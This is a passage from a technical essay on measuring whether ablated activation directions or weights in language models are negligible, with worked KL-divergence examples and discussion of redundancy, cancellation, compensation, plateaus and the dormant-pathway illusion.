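Most importantly, the limit applies only to the distribution the inputs came from. A violation rate below 0.1% on encyclopedia articles does not imply a low rate on source code or on prompts designed to cause a failure. The difference can be large, as it was between Kuleshova and colleagues' two sets of questions. If the claim covers several kinds of text, each kind needs its own sample and limit.

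### From one token to a whole text

A language model makes a prediction at every position, so a text of 500 tokens involves 500 predictions. If 0.1% of positions violate the limit and the violations occur independently, about 39% of 500-token texts contain at least one. A rule that allows 1 violation in 1,000 is therefore much stricter if it counts texts than if it counts tokens.

Small changes at each position also add up. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. Let P and P′ be the distributions over whole texts of T tokens that the original and ablated models would write. Then

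KL(P‖P′) = Σₜ E[ KL(pₜ‖p′ₜ) ]

The sum runs over the T positions, pₜ and p′ₜ are the two models' predictions at position t given the same preceding tokens, and E averages over texts generated by the original model. This equation is exact. If the divergence averages 0.01 nats per token, the total over 500 tokens is 5 nats.

At 5 nats, the ablated model gives the original model's texts about 1/150 of the probability that the original model gives them, again as a geometric average. Pinsker's inequality then gives no guarantee, because its limit, √(5/2), is greater than 1. To guarantee that the probability of any property of the whole text changes by at most 0.1, the total has to be at most 0.02 nats, or 0.00004 nats per token.

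An ablated model can have a large total divergence and still write well. It can express the same answer in many ways, and small shifts in word choice add up even if every version is equally good. But the same total of 5 nats could also come from a single position, such as the one that contains the answer to a question. Reporting the largest divergence within each text, along with the average per token, distinguishes these cases.

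A researcher can also ablate at one position or at many. Later positions use attention to read from earlier ones, so an ablation at one position can affect the predictions there and at every later position. If a researcher ablates at one token and measures only the prediction immediately after it, a subspace that stores information for later use can seem to do nothing. To test whether the model can do without the subspace throughout a text, the researcher has to ablate at all positions in the same run. Effects at different positions can interact, but approximations often omit these interactions. Thrash and colleagues left them out of their sensitivity estimates because a 500-token text would have needed 250,000 large matrices.

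Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured how soon an edit changes what a model writes. Guda removed the direction that the unembedding assigns to the predicted token, then took the 12 directions along which the rest of the activation varies most between prompts as one subspace, and the next 16 as another. In ten models, about 70% of the way through the layers, Guda rotated the activation within one of these subspaces by a fixed random amount at every step of generating a response.

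Rotating the first subspace changed the first token of the response for 64% of prompts. Where the response changed, the first difference came after an average of about 1.2 matching tokens. With the second subspace, only 28% of responses differed at the first token, and an average of 5.6 tokens matched. In all ten models, rotating the second subspace took longer to have an effect. Changes to the first subspace often altered what kind of response the model gave, while changes to the second mostly altered its content.

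A test that checked only whether the first token changed would therefore have missed most of the responses that the second edit affected. Guda suggests that models keep directions for immediate output separate from directions for later output. At least part of the delay may have a simpler explanation. Guda applied the edit at every step, so an edit with a weaker effect at each step would also take longer, on average, to change a token. Ablating at a single position and measuring the KL divergence at each later position would help distinguish the two explanations, because a direction that stores information for later should have little effect at first and a larger effect further on.

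### Fixed text or the altered model's own text

To measure divergence along a text, a researcher can give the original and ablated models the same tokens or let the ablated model write its own. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had the original model answer a prompt, then gave both models the preceding tokens of that answer at each position. They computed the KL divergence between the models' predictions and averaged it over the positions. They used the same tokens for both models so that the result would reflect differences in the predictions, not the effects of different preceding text.

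If the original model samples its answers from its unmodified probabilities, the sum of these divergences, averaged over many answers, is the KL(P‖P′) in the equation above. Human text can replace the model's answers, but the sum then measures how closely the two models' predictions agree on what people write, rather than the divergence between their distributions over texts. That agreement may matter more for a model that mainly processes documents.

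The drawback of testing on fixed text is that the ablated model never continues from its own errors. If it would have chosen a wrong word and then built on it, the test records only the shift in probability at that word. When the model generates its own text, one changed token can alter everything that follows. If both models always choose their most likely token, and the ablation changes that choice at 0.5% of positions, a 500-token response has only about an 8% chance of matching the original throughout.

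In Guda's results, halving part of the activation at an early layer caused a KL divergence of only 0.047 nats in a single pass. But when the models wrote whole responses, always choosing the most likely token, only 38.8% of the responses were identical to the originals. The single-pass figure therefore understates the change, though the low rate of exact matches exaggerates the damage because most of the changed responses were coherent rewordings.

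Comparing two freely written responses position by position is not very useful after they first differ, because the models are then continuing different texts. It is more informative to report how often the responses match exactly, how many tokens match before the first difference, and whether both responses complete the task. A control run is also necessary. If the model samples its tokens, two runs of the unaltered model will differ too, so the researcher needs to measure how often that happens before attributing a difference to the ablation. In one experiment, Guda put the original activation back at every step and confirmed that this reproduced the original response exactly.

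The researcher can also have the ablated model generate the text instead of the original model, then sum KL(p′‖p) over the positions in that text, as Entesari and colleagues do in steering. This can reveal strange outputs that a test on the original model's texts would miss, because those texts rarely contain the contexts that produce them.

Fixed text is better for testing a claim about what the model computes at each step, because it gives an exact divergence at every position and makes it easy to find the positions that caused a violation. Testing a claim that users would not notice the ablation requires the ablated model to write its own text. A low divergence on fixed text is still encouraging for that claim, but the total divergence over a typical response predicts what users will see better than the average per token does.

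## How effects too small to notice singly add up

There may be hundreds of directions that each cause a negligible KL divergence when ablated alone. The model may still depend on the subspace they span, because ablating them all together can cause a divergence many times larger than the sum of the separate ones. For small edits, a short formula shows when this happens.

### Adding up the logit changes

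Let Δᵢ be the change in the logits when a researcher ablates direction i alone. If the edits are small, the later layers respond almost linearly, so removing n directions together changes the logits by about Δ₁ + … + Δₙ. The KL divergence is then about half the variance of this sum, weighted as before by the original probabilities p:

KL ≈ ½ Var_p(Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) = Σᵢ ½ Var_p(Δᵢ) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Cov_p(Δᵢ, Δⱼ)

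The variance terms are the separate divergences. The other terms are covariances, one for each pair of directions, and tests of single directions don't measure them. For 100 directions, there are 4,950 pairs.

Suppose each of n directions alone has an effect of ε nats. If the effects are uncorrelated, the total is nε. If every direction changes the logits in the same way, the changes add before we square them, so the total is n²ε. With n = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the total is 0.01 nats for uncorrelated effects and 1 nat for aligned ones.

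If the average correlation between pairs is ρ, the total is nε(1 + (n − 1)ρ). When there are many directions, even a small positive ρ makes the total much larger.

| Average correlation | 100 directions at 0.0001 nats each | 1,000 directions at 0.00001 nats each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.02 nats | 0.11 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.11 nats | 1.0 nats |
| 1 | 1 nat | 10 nats |

To keep the divergence from ablating 1,000 directions together under 0.01 nats, we can allow each direction 0.00001 nats if their effects are uncorrelated. If we don't know how the effects align, we can guarantee the joint limit only if each direction's divergence is at most 0.01/1,000², or 0.00000001 nats. More generally, if the separate divergences are ε₁, …, εₙ, the worst-case joint divergence is (√ε₁ + … + √εₙ)². Standard 32-bit code cannot reliably measure a divergence as small as 0.00000001 nats,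 since Yang and colleagues found large errors in PyTorch's scores below about a millionth of a nat. One joint ablation is therefore quicker and more accurate than 1,000 separate tests.

Strong correlations are likely on some inputs. When only two next tokens are plausible, the divergence depends almost entirely on the difference between their logits, so the effects of any two directions nearly match or nearly oppose each other. If the signs of these effects are random, the covariances mostly cancel and the total averages nε, although it would exceed 3.8 times that average on about 5% of inputs. The signs may not be random, however, because training adjusts every part of the model to predict the next token, and several directions may therefore carry evidence for the same answer. Removing any one of them would then lower that answer's logit, and removing them all would add these reductions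 together.

### Where the small-change formula stops holding

The aligned total of 1 nat is too large for the formula to be accurate. In the earlier example with three names, "Alice" had a probability of 10%. Suppose each of 100 ablations raises the logit of "Alice" by 0.047, an effect of 0.0001 nats. For ten ablations, the formula gives 0.01 nats and the exact value is 0.0113. For all 100, it gives 1 nat and the exact value is 2.02. If each ablation instead lowers the logit by 0.047, the exact values are 0.0088 nats for ten and 0.37 nats for all 100. In this example, the formula is within about 15% at 0.01 nats but off by a factor of two or more at 1 nat.

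These figures assume that the logit changes themselves add up. This can fail for a joint edit even if it holds for every pair of small edits, because the joint edit is longer. The lengths of perpendicular components combine by the Pythagorean theorem, so removing 100 components of equal length moves the activation 10 times as far as removing one. Mudarisov and colleagues prove that, near the original activation, the error of the quadratic approximation grows at most with the cube of the edit's length. The approximation itself grows with the square. Making an edit 10 times as long in the same direction therefore makes the predicted divergence 100 times as large, but the limit on the error 1,000 times as large. Beyond the range of the approximation, later layers may compensate for the removed components or saturate, and adding up the single effects then gives the wrong total.

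### Eigenvectors remove the cross terms for one input

A careful choice of directions can make the covariances vanish. Suppose the ablation removes components a₁, …, aₙ along perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, vₙ. In terms of the pullback Fisher operator K, which predicts the divergence from small changes to the activation, the total is

KL ≈ ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ vᵢᵀKvⱼ

If the vectors are eigenvectors of K, then Kvⱼ = λⱼvⱼ, and every term with i ≠ j is zero because vᵢ and vⱼ are perpendicular. The total is then ½ Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ², the sum of the separate predictions.

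This works for one input, but each input has its own K, usually with different eigenvectors, and a fixed subspace has to work for all of them. Mudarisov and colleagues average K over a set of examples. The cross terms between the eigenvectors of this average K are zero when averaged over the examples, but they can be large on every single input.

For example, suppose v₁ and v₂ each have a sensitivity vᵀKv of 0.01 on every input, and the cross term v₁ᵀKv₂ is 0.009 on half of the inputs and −0.009 on the other half. The cross term averages to zero, so v₁ and v₂ behave like eigenvectors of the averaged operator. According to that operator, removing a component of length 1 along each changes the output by 0.01 nats in total. If the two components always have the same sign, the actual change is 0.019 nats on half of the inputs and 0.001 nats on the rest. The mean is correct, but half of the inputs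 exceed a per-input limit of 0.015 nats.

The averaged operator can also predict the wrong mean, because an ablation removes different amounts on different inputs. If the two components have the same sign when the cross term is positive and opposite signs when it is negative, the effect is 0.019 nats on every input, but the averaged operator predicts a mean of only about half that.

### Discarding the tail of the eigenvalues

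Suppose we keep the top k eigenvectors of K for one input and discard the rest. Let δ_tail be the part of the edit that lies along the discarded directions. Mudarisov and colleagues give the bound

½ δ_tailᵀ K δ_tail ≤ ½ λₖ₊₁ ‖δ_tail‖²

Here λₖ₊₁ is the largest discarded eigenvalue. The bound treats the whole edit as if it lay along the most sensitive discarded direction. If that eigenvalue is 0.0001 and the edit has length 10, the predicted effect is at most 0.005 nats. But an edit with a component of length 1 along each of 4,000 discarded directions has a squared length of 4,000, which raises the limit to 0.2 nats. A small λₖ₊₁ therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect when many directions are discarded. The predicted effect, ½ Σ λᵢaᵢ² over those directions, may be far below the bound if most of their eigenvalues are much smaller than the largest.

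To choose how many directions to keep, Mudarisov and colleagues use a simpler rule. They keep the smallest k for which

Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ ≤ τ Σᵢ λᵢ

In this rule, τ is a share of the total, not a tolerance in nats. They set τ to 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 and, at a fixed amount of compression, compared ranks chosen by the rule with the same rank in every layer. The rule helped most at 0.05 and 0.1, where it raised perplexity less than equal ranks did in several small and medium-sized models. It made less difference in some Llama and Gemma models.

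The rule can be applied without computing thousands of tiny eigenvalues. The trace of K is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so subtracting the leading ones from it leaves the tail. Mudarisov and colleagues estimate the trace by drawing random vectors ξ with entries of +1 and −1 and averaging ξᵀKξ. The estimate has to be precise, because if the tail is 1% of the total, a 1% error in the trace can double the estimated tail or reduce it to zero.

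The comparison with equal ranks supports the rule for dividing a compression budget between layers, but the rule does not limit the KL divergence. Mudarisov and colleagues call the sum of the discarded eigenvalues a proxy. It leaves out the lengths aᵢ of the components that the ablation removes. Suppose the eigenvalues sum to 2 and we discard 1% of that, or 0.02. The expected KL divergence is 0.01 nats if the squared component along each discarded direction averages 1, but the formula gives 1 nat if it averages 100. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, so estimating the KL divergence in nats requires weighting each eigenvalue by the squared component along its direction.

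### Theorems that sum the discarded eigenvalues

Engineers had already studied a similar problem in simulations with hundreds of inputs. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, look for the few combinations of inputs that most affect a simulation's result f. They average the product of its gradient with itself, C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ], and keep the n leading eigenvectors. They then approximate f by its average over the discarded coordinates, given the values of the kept ones. The mean squared error is at most

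C₁ (λₙ₊₁ + … + λₘ)

where m is the number of inputs and the constant C₁ depends only on how the inputs are distributed. Because the bound adds up the discarded eigenvalues, 4,000 of them at 0.00001 count as much as a single one at 0.04. A test that looked only at the largest would miss this.

The bound doubles if a single random draw of the discarded coordinates replaces the average. This is like resampling in an ablation, except that the draw must come from the distribution of the discarded coordinates given the kept ones. Ordinary resampling draws them independently of the kept ones.

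Constantine and colleagues also show what happens if the directions themselves contain errors, as they do when someone estimates them from a sample. If the error in the eigenvectors is at most η, the bound becomes

C₁ ( η √(λ₁ + … + λₙ) + √(λₙ₊₁ + … + λₘ) )²

If the subspace is estimated with some error, the discarded subspace tilts slightly towards the sensitive directions, so the large eigenvalues also contribute to the bound. Suppose the kept eigenvalues sum to 1 and the discarded ones to 0.0001. An error of 0.01 in the estimated subspace makes the bound four times as large, and an error of 0.1 makes it 121 times as large. A small estimated sum for the discarded eigenvalues is therefore weak evidence that the discarded directions can be ignored, unless the subspace estimate is accurate.

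*Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions* (Zahm, Constantine and colleagues, 2018) is a closer parallel because it covers functions with many outputs, as a language model has. It replaces C with H = E[JᵀRJ], where J is the Jacobian and R is a fixed matrix that weights the outputs. The averaged pullback Fisher operator has the same form, except that its weighting F changes with the input. For Gaussian inputs, the mean squared error, weighted by R, is at most the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. These eigenvalues account for the spread of the inputs. If the inputs vary independently along the eigenvectors of H, each eigenvalue is the sensitivity along a direction multiplied by the variance along it, so it includes the lengths that the share rule leaves out.

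The bound equals the true error for linear functions, but it can rank directions wrongly when a function rises and falls rapidly. Take f = sin(x₁) + 0.5 sin(4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent with a variance of 1. Discarding x₁ gives a mean squared error of 0.43, and discarding x₂ gives only 0.125. The bounds are 0.57 and 2.0, so minimising the bound would discard x₁, the more important input. The bound for x₂ is large because the second term has steep slopes, even though its value stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The original paper constructs a family of such functions for which minimising the bound selects the worst possible subspace, although the bound itself still holds.

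Zahm, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Certified dimension reduction in nonlinear Bayesian inverse problems*, proved a similar result for the KL divergence. They infer unknown quantities from noisy measurements, and simplify the problem by discarding directions about which the measurements give little information. The divergence between the full and simplified distributions over the unknowns is at most κ/2 times the sum of the eigenvalues of the discarded directions, where κ is 1 if the distribution before the measurements was Gaussian. They keep just enough directions for this bound to meet a chosen tolerance. In a Gaussian example, the bound was close to twice the true divergence when the discarded directions had little effect.

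Those distributions describe unknown quantities, not next tokens, so the result does not guarantee that a language model can nearly ignore a given subspace. All three theorems also depend on how the inputs are distributed, and activations are unlikely to be Gaussian. Unlike the tail bound for K, the theorems cover large changes as well as small ones, because they average gradients over the whole distribution. But like any limit on an average, they give little protection on rare inputs.

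### Thousands of weak directions against four prominent ones

Guda measured the combined effect of many weak directions. The experiment used ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and 224 prompts, consisting of 14 short-answer questions worded 16 ways each. About an eighth of the way through the layers, Guda split each activation as in the rotation experiment, setting aside the predicted token's direction and then two small subspaces along which the prompts differed most. The first and more prominent of these had about four dimensions here. The remainder had thousands of dimensions, and each direction in it was only weakly aligned with the prediction.

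Guda edited one part at a time in a single pass and averaged the KL divergence over the ten models.

| Part of the activation | Edit | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder, thousands of dimensions | Halve its length | 0.047 nats |
| Prominent subspace, about four dimensions | Rotate it at random | 0.052 nats |
| Remainder, thousands of dimensions | Shuffle its coordinates and flip signs at random | 2.8 nats |

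Halving the remainder therefore moved the output about as much as randomising the four prominent directions. If effects within each group are equal and uncorrelated, each prominent direction accounts for 0.013 nats and each direction in the remainder, assuming there are 4,000, for about 0.00001. If the effects in the remainder were equal but perfectly aligned, halving a single direction would produce a divergence of only about 0.000000003 nats. Guda did not report the effects of single directions, but in both cases every direction in the remainder would fall within a tolerance of 0.01 nats, while halving them all together produces a divergence almost five times that tolerance.

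The experiment does not show that the two parts are equally important, because the two edits differ in kind and size. Halving a component keeps its direction and moves it by half its length. The random rotation kept the length but turned the prominent part by about 102 degrees on average, moving it by roughly one and a half times its length. Later layers also undid most of this rotation before the output.

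Halving the remainder is a particularly gentle edit if the remainder makes up most of the activation's length. It then comes close to halving the whole vector, and the normalisation at the start of the next layer cancels uniform rescaling. Shuffling the remainder, which keeps its length but destroys its direction, had 60 times the effect of halving it. The 0.047 nats from halving is therefore a poor estimate of what the remainder contributes to the prediction. Ablation would be a larger change than halving because it would replace the whole remainder.

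### Removing hundreds of millions of weights

The largest test of how small effects add up concerns weights rather than activation directions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by the Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Wu and Batson rewrote a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters as direct connections between interpretable units. The units are tokens, positions, output logits and 4,096 features that stand in for the MLP's neurons. Each of the 331,350,016 connections has its own weight, which the original model stores only implicitly as a product of its matrices.

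Turner and colleagues scored the weights on effectiveness and helpfulness. A weight's effectiveness is ½ E[Var_p(a)], where a is the vector of its contributions to the logits and E is an average over text. This approximates the KL divergence from removing that weight alone when the change is small. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when it is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. They estimated effectiveness for every weight over about 537 million tokens. Doing the same for helpfulness took too much compute, so they measured it on samples of the weights.

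The effectiveness scores of all the weights sum to 5.2 nats, an average of 0.000000016 nats each. Almost any tolerance would count a typical weight as negligible, even though together the weights account for nearly all of what the model does. There is also no natural cutoff. Among the weights from the token "IN", effectiveness varied by ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between effective and ineffective weights.

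Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. At each stage, every removed weight had an effectiveness below some threshold. If the effects were uncorrelated, the total divergence would be at most the number of removed weights multiplied by that threshold. We can compare this bound with the measured rise in loss.

| Share of weights kept | Weights removed | Threshold in nats | Removed × threshold | Measured rise in loss |
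|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 149 million | 9.148 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0014 | 0.00015 |
| 30% | 232 million | 1.283 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| 15% | 282 million | 8.047 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.227 | 0.070 |

The measured rise was about a third of the product at 30% and 15%, and about a tenth at 55%. It should be lower than the product, because most of the removed weights score well below the threshold. The n² rule would have been useless here, because it allows a divergence of about 7 million nats for the 232 million weights removed at 30%, while guessing uniformly among the model's 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.3 nats.

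Even so, the product is not a strict upper bound, because it leaves out the covariances between weights. If many of the removed weights had pushed the logits the same way, the damage could have exceeded the product. Each score also describes the effect of removing one weight from an otherwise intact model, and Turner and colleagues expect nonlinear effects when many weights are removed at once. For weights that control attention, the scores leave out some covariances even within the effect of a single weight.

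The comparison also mixes two output measures, because the scores estimate a KL divergence while the experiment measured loss. Some of the removed weights were harmful, so the KL divergence at 30% could be larger than 0.011 nats.

The near-additive result may not carry over to activation directions. A weight from the token "IN" has an effect only where "IN" appears, so many pairs of weights rarely or never act on the same prediction, and their covariance is close to zero. By contrast, an activation usually has some component along every direction in the residual stream at every position. The effects of these directions have many more chances to align, and only a joint ablation can measure how much they do.

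## Why removing directions together can differ from removing each alone

The rule for small effects assumes that logit changes add up, but ablations are often large enough to break it. Let Δ_A and Δ_B be the changes in the logit difference when a researcher removes direction A or direction B alone, and Δ_AB the change from removing both. The interaction between them is

I = Δ_AB − Δ_A − Δ_B

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) proves that interactions of this kind grow with the distance between the original and replaced activations. They are negligible where the model is nearly affine, meaning its output changes at an almost constant rate between those activations. Three or more components can also interact as a group, so testing every pair is not enough. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the task with two names, replacing one component at a time hid the effects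 of some components and exaggerated those of others, because each component's effect depended on the state of the rest.

### Redundancy

Suppose that directions A and B each carry evidence of strength 1 for the right one of two answers, and that later layers compute the logit difference between the answers as 5 × min(A + B, 1). With both directions present, the logit difference is 5. Removing either one alone leaves it at 5, so each removal passes any tolerance. Removing both lowers it to 0, and the probability of the right answer falls from 99.3% to 50%.

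Removing one of two copies goes undetected only if later layers stop responding to additional evidence beyond some level. If the logit difference were instead 2.5 × (A + B), removing either copy would lower it by 2.5 logits, and a single-removal test would detect the change. With three copies, any one of which is enough, removing any two would also pass the test.

Removing the known copy first can reveal a hidden one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed the attention heads known to supply the right name in GPT-2 small, then ranked the remaining heads as possible backups. The ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. When it instead removed random heads with the same damaging effect, the figure was 43%, no better than chance. The backups therefore compensate for the loss of particular heads rather than for damage in general. The method also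 needs a fairly accurate starting set, since adding four irrelevant heads to the correct set lowered the figure to 74%.

Some behaviours seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that four models use for animacy (whether something is alive) and searched the remaining connections for another. The search found almost nothing in any of the models, though it could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

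### Cancellation

In the example with three names, suppose that direction A lowers the logit of "Alice" by 3 and direction B raises it by 3. Removing A alone gives the KL divergence of 0.77 nats calculated earlier, and removing B alone gives 0.20 nats, but removing both changes nothing. A subspace can therefore pass a joint test even though each direction that spans it fails alone. The directions don't need to interact for this to happen, because their logit changes add up to zero.

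An engineer who wants a smaller model can discard both directions, but someone explaining the model has to be more careful, because A and B may cancel only on the tested inputs. If B raises the logit by just 1 on another text, removing both directions changes the logit by 2 on that text.

Partial cancellation seems to be common in normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers wrote in partly opposite directions, with cosine similarities typically between −0.3 and −0.15. Two random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity of about ±0.016. At a similarity of −0.2, a layer cancels a fifth of the previous layer's vector if its own vector is equally long. The pattern develops during pretraining, and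 GPT-2 and the Phi models do not have it.

Patrawala and colleagues also measured how a layer responds to small changes along the directions in which the previous layer wrote most. The responses formed two clusters. In one, the layer subtracted about as much as the previous layer had added, and in the other it added about half as much again. A component in the first cluster can look ignorable if a researcher ablates it between the two layers, because the next layer would have removed it anyway and now has nothing to subtract. But if the researcher ablates it while holding the next layer's output at its normal value, that output still includes the subtraction, and nothing offsets it.

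### Compensation

Later layers can also compensate when an earlier layer is ablated. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model by replacing the layer's output, using 1,209 prompts about facts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the top token's logit more than it did in the intact model. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

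Suppose component A contributes 2 logits to the output, and a later component B normally contributes nothing but adds 1.4 logits when A is missing. Removing A lowers the output by 0.6 logits, removing B changes nothing, and removing both lowers it by 2 logits. Removing either one alone is therefore within a tolerance of 1 logit, but removing both is not.

The name "Hydra effect" suggests that some components switch on in response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a simpler explanation, in which ablation removes a signal that other components were already opposing. They studied four models that had to judge whether a statement was true. In each, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons from its normal value (λ = 1) through none (λ = 0) to the value for the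 opposite verdict (λ = −1), and measured what later directions contributed:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is a constant for each direction and verdict, and γ is the slope. Straight lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is evidence against directions switching on only after the signal is lost, which would make their contributions stay flat and then jump. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 directions and negative for 52. Directions with a negative slope are counterweights, which oppose the signal in proportion to its strength. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads that the experiment could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

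Removing only A can give the same result whether B is a backup or a counterweight. Suppose B is a counterweight that always subtracts 70% of A's contribution. If A adds 2 logits, B subtracts 1.4, so together they contribute 0.6.

| What B does | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies 1.4 logits only when A is missing | −0.6 | 0 | −2 |
| Always subtracts 70% of A's contribution | −0.6 | +1.4 | −0.6 |

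If B is a counterweight to A, the small effect of removing A accurately measures what A contributes after B's response. If B is a backup, that effect understates how much the model depends on having A or a replacement for it. Only removing B as well can distinguish these cases.

Ahmad and colleagues studied one kind of question in the four larger models and chose directions whose output words concern truth or falsity, so true backups may be more common elsewhere. They also found that, in the models with two main neurons, small changes to both neurons at once moved the later directions more than the separate changes did in total. They attribute this to the other neuron still carrying part of the signal when they altered only one.

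The usual ignorability test removes several directions at one layer and leaves all later layers running, so those layers may compensate for the removal. If they restore a fixed share of whatever is lost, the effect of each direction shrinks by that share, and the effects still add up. If they can restore only a limited amount, removing directions together can have a larger effect than the sum of removing each alone. For example, suppose later layers can restore at most 1.5 logits and each of five directions contributes 1 logit. Removing any one direction then has no visible effect, but removing all five leaves a loss of 3.5 logits after the later layers restore 1.5 of the 5 lost.

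### Thresholds and activation plateaus

Small edits can have no effect until their total crosses a threshold. Suppose a neuron receives a signal s and outputs max(0, s − 1), and each unit of output adds 4 logits to a wrong answer. The signal is normally 0, and removing any one of ten directions adds 0.15 to it. Removing six directions raises the signal to 0.9, which doesn't change the output. Removing seven adds 0.2 logits to the wrong answer, and removing all ten adds 2. A researcher could test every group of up to six directions without finding any effect. The derivatives at the original activation are also zero, so the pullback Fisher operator would not detect the effect either.

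Language models show something similar for whole activations. In the 2024 forum post *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan rotated early activations of GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping their length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the activation by roughly two thirds of its length. Stefan calls this flat region an activation plateau. For artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the divergence rose as soon as the rotation began.

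The proposed explanation is error correction. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and each active feature creates a little noise in others. A model that suppresses small feature values would remove this noise, along with any random edit that spreads thinly over thousands of features. Stefan cautions that the plateaus may have a more trivial cause, such as odd behaviour on unusual activations. Because of a problem with the baseline, Stefan later lost confidence in a related finding that edits towards other real activations leave the plateau sooner than random edits do.

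If each feature had its own threshold, edits to many features could all stay below their limits and remain harmless together. If the model responds to the overall size of an edit, they would add up. An experiment published in July 2026 measured where models lie between these cases. The researchers rotated early activations of Gemma-2-9B towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which a late activation had moved by more than a set amount. They then fitted the curve

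xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

Here x is the size of the edit along the first direction, divided by the size at which an edit along that direction alone ends the plateau, and y is the same for the second direction. If the exponent p is 2, the squares add up, as in the quadratic formula for the KL divergence. After rescaling for how sensitive each direction is, a mixture then ends the plateau at the same size as either direction alone. With a larger exponent, a mixture has to be larger to end the plateau. With an infinite exponent, the edit along one direction would not affect the threshold for the other.

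| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: the average difference between paired texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| The most active features of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions optimised to have a large effect on later activations | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
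| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |
| Directions along which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |

The first row covers 318 pairs drawn from 33 directions, which represent 14 concepts such as gender and wealth, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. The researchers repeated the measurement for contrastive directions in five more models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. They also varied the layers, the text and the output measure, including the KL divergence. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. The exponent fell towards 2 as they rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, so it depends on the particular directions.

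An exponent of 2.42 is much closer to 2 than to separate thresholds. An equal mixture of two directions has to be about 6% longer than a single direction to end the plateau, compared with 41% if the thresholds were separate. If the same rule held for 100 directions, edits that each reached 15% of their own limit would together end the plateau. With an exponent of 2, 10% would be enough. These figures are extrapolations, because the experiment tested only pairs and added directions instead of ablating them. They suggest that even when there is a plateau, removing many directions together can be harmful although removing each alone is harmless.

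### The dormant-pathway illusion

A single direction can also look important when the model does not normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input, but the output does not depend on it, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third unit transmits x.

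Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher replaces part of the hidden activation with its value for an input of 5. Replacing the first unit doesn't change the output, because that unit is disconnected. Replacing the second doesn't either, because it is 0 for both inputs. But replacing the component along the diagonal between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2, turns the activation from (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the difference in the disconnected unit pushes the dormant one to a value it never normally takes, but the researcher could mistake this for evidence that the network stores x along the diagonal. Zeroing the component along the diagonal is just as misleading, since it changes the output from 1 to 0.

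Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small. On the task with two names, they used gradient descent to search an MLP layer for a direction that stores which name came first. Replacing the activation's component along this direction with its value from a prompt with the names in the opposite order removed 46.7% of the logit difference, but replacing the whole layer's activation slightly increased it. The layer's output weights ignore at least three quarters of its 3,072 hidden dimensions. The part of the direction that these weights ignore had no effect alone, and the remaining part removed only 13.5%. By contrast, a direction found in the residual stream kept most of its effect after they removed the part that the model could not read (127.5%, compared with 140.7% before).

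The illusion is closely related to cancellation. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal, and later layers subtract one from the other. Their contributions cancel, so the pair has no effect. We can also describe the same activation by the sum and difference of the two numbers. The sum is disconnected, because it varies without affecting the output, and the difference is dormant, because it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. Editing only the first number changes both. Makelov and colleagues recognise this equivalence, but consider it implausible that so many MLP layers contain useful pairs that cancel exactly.

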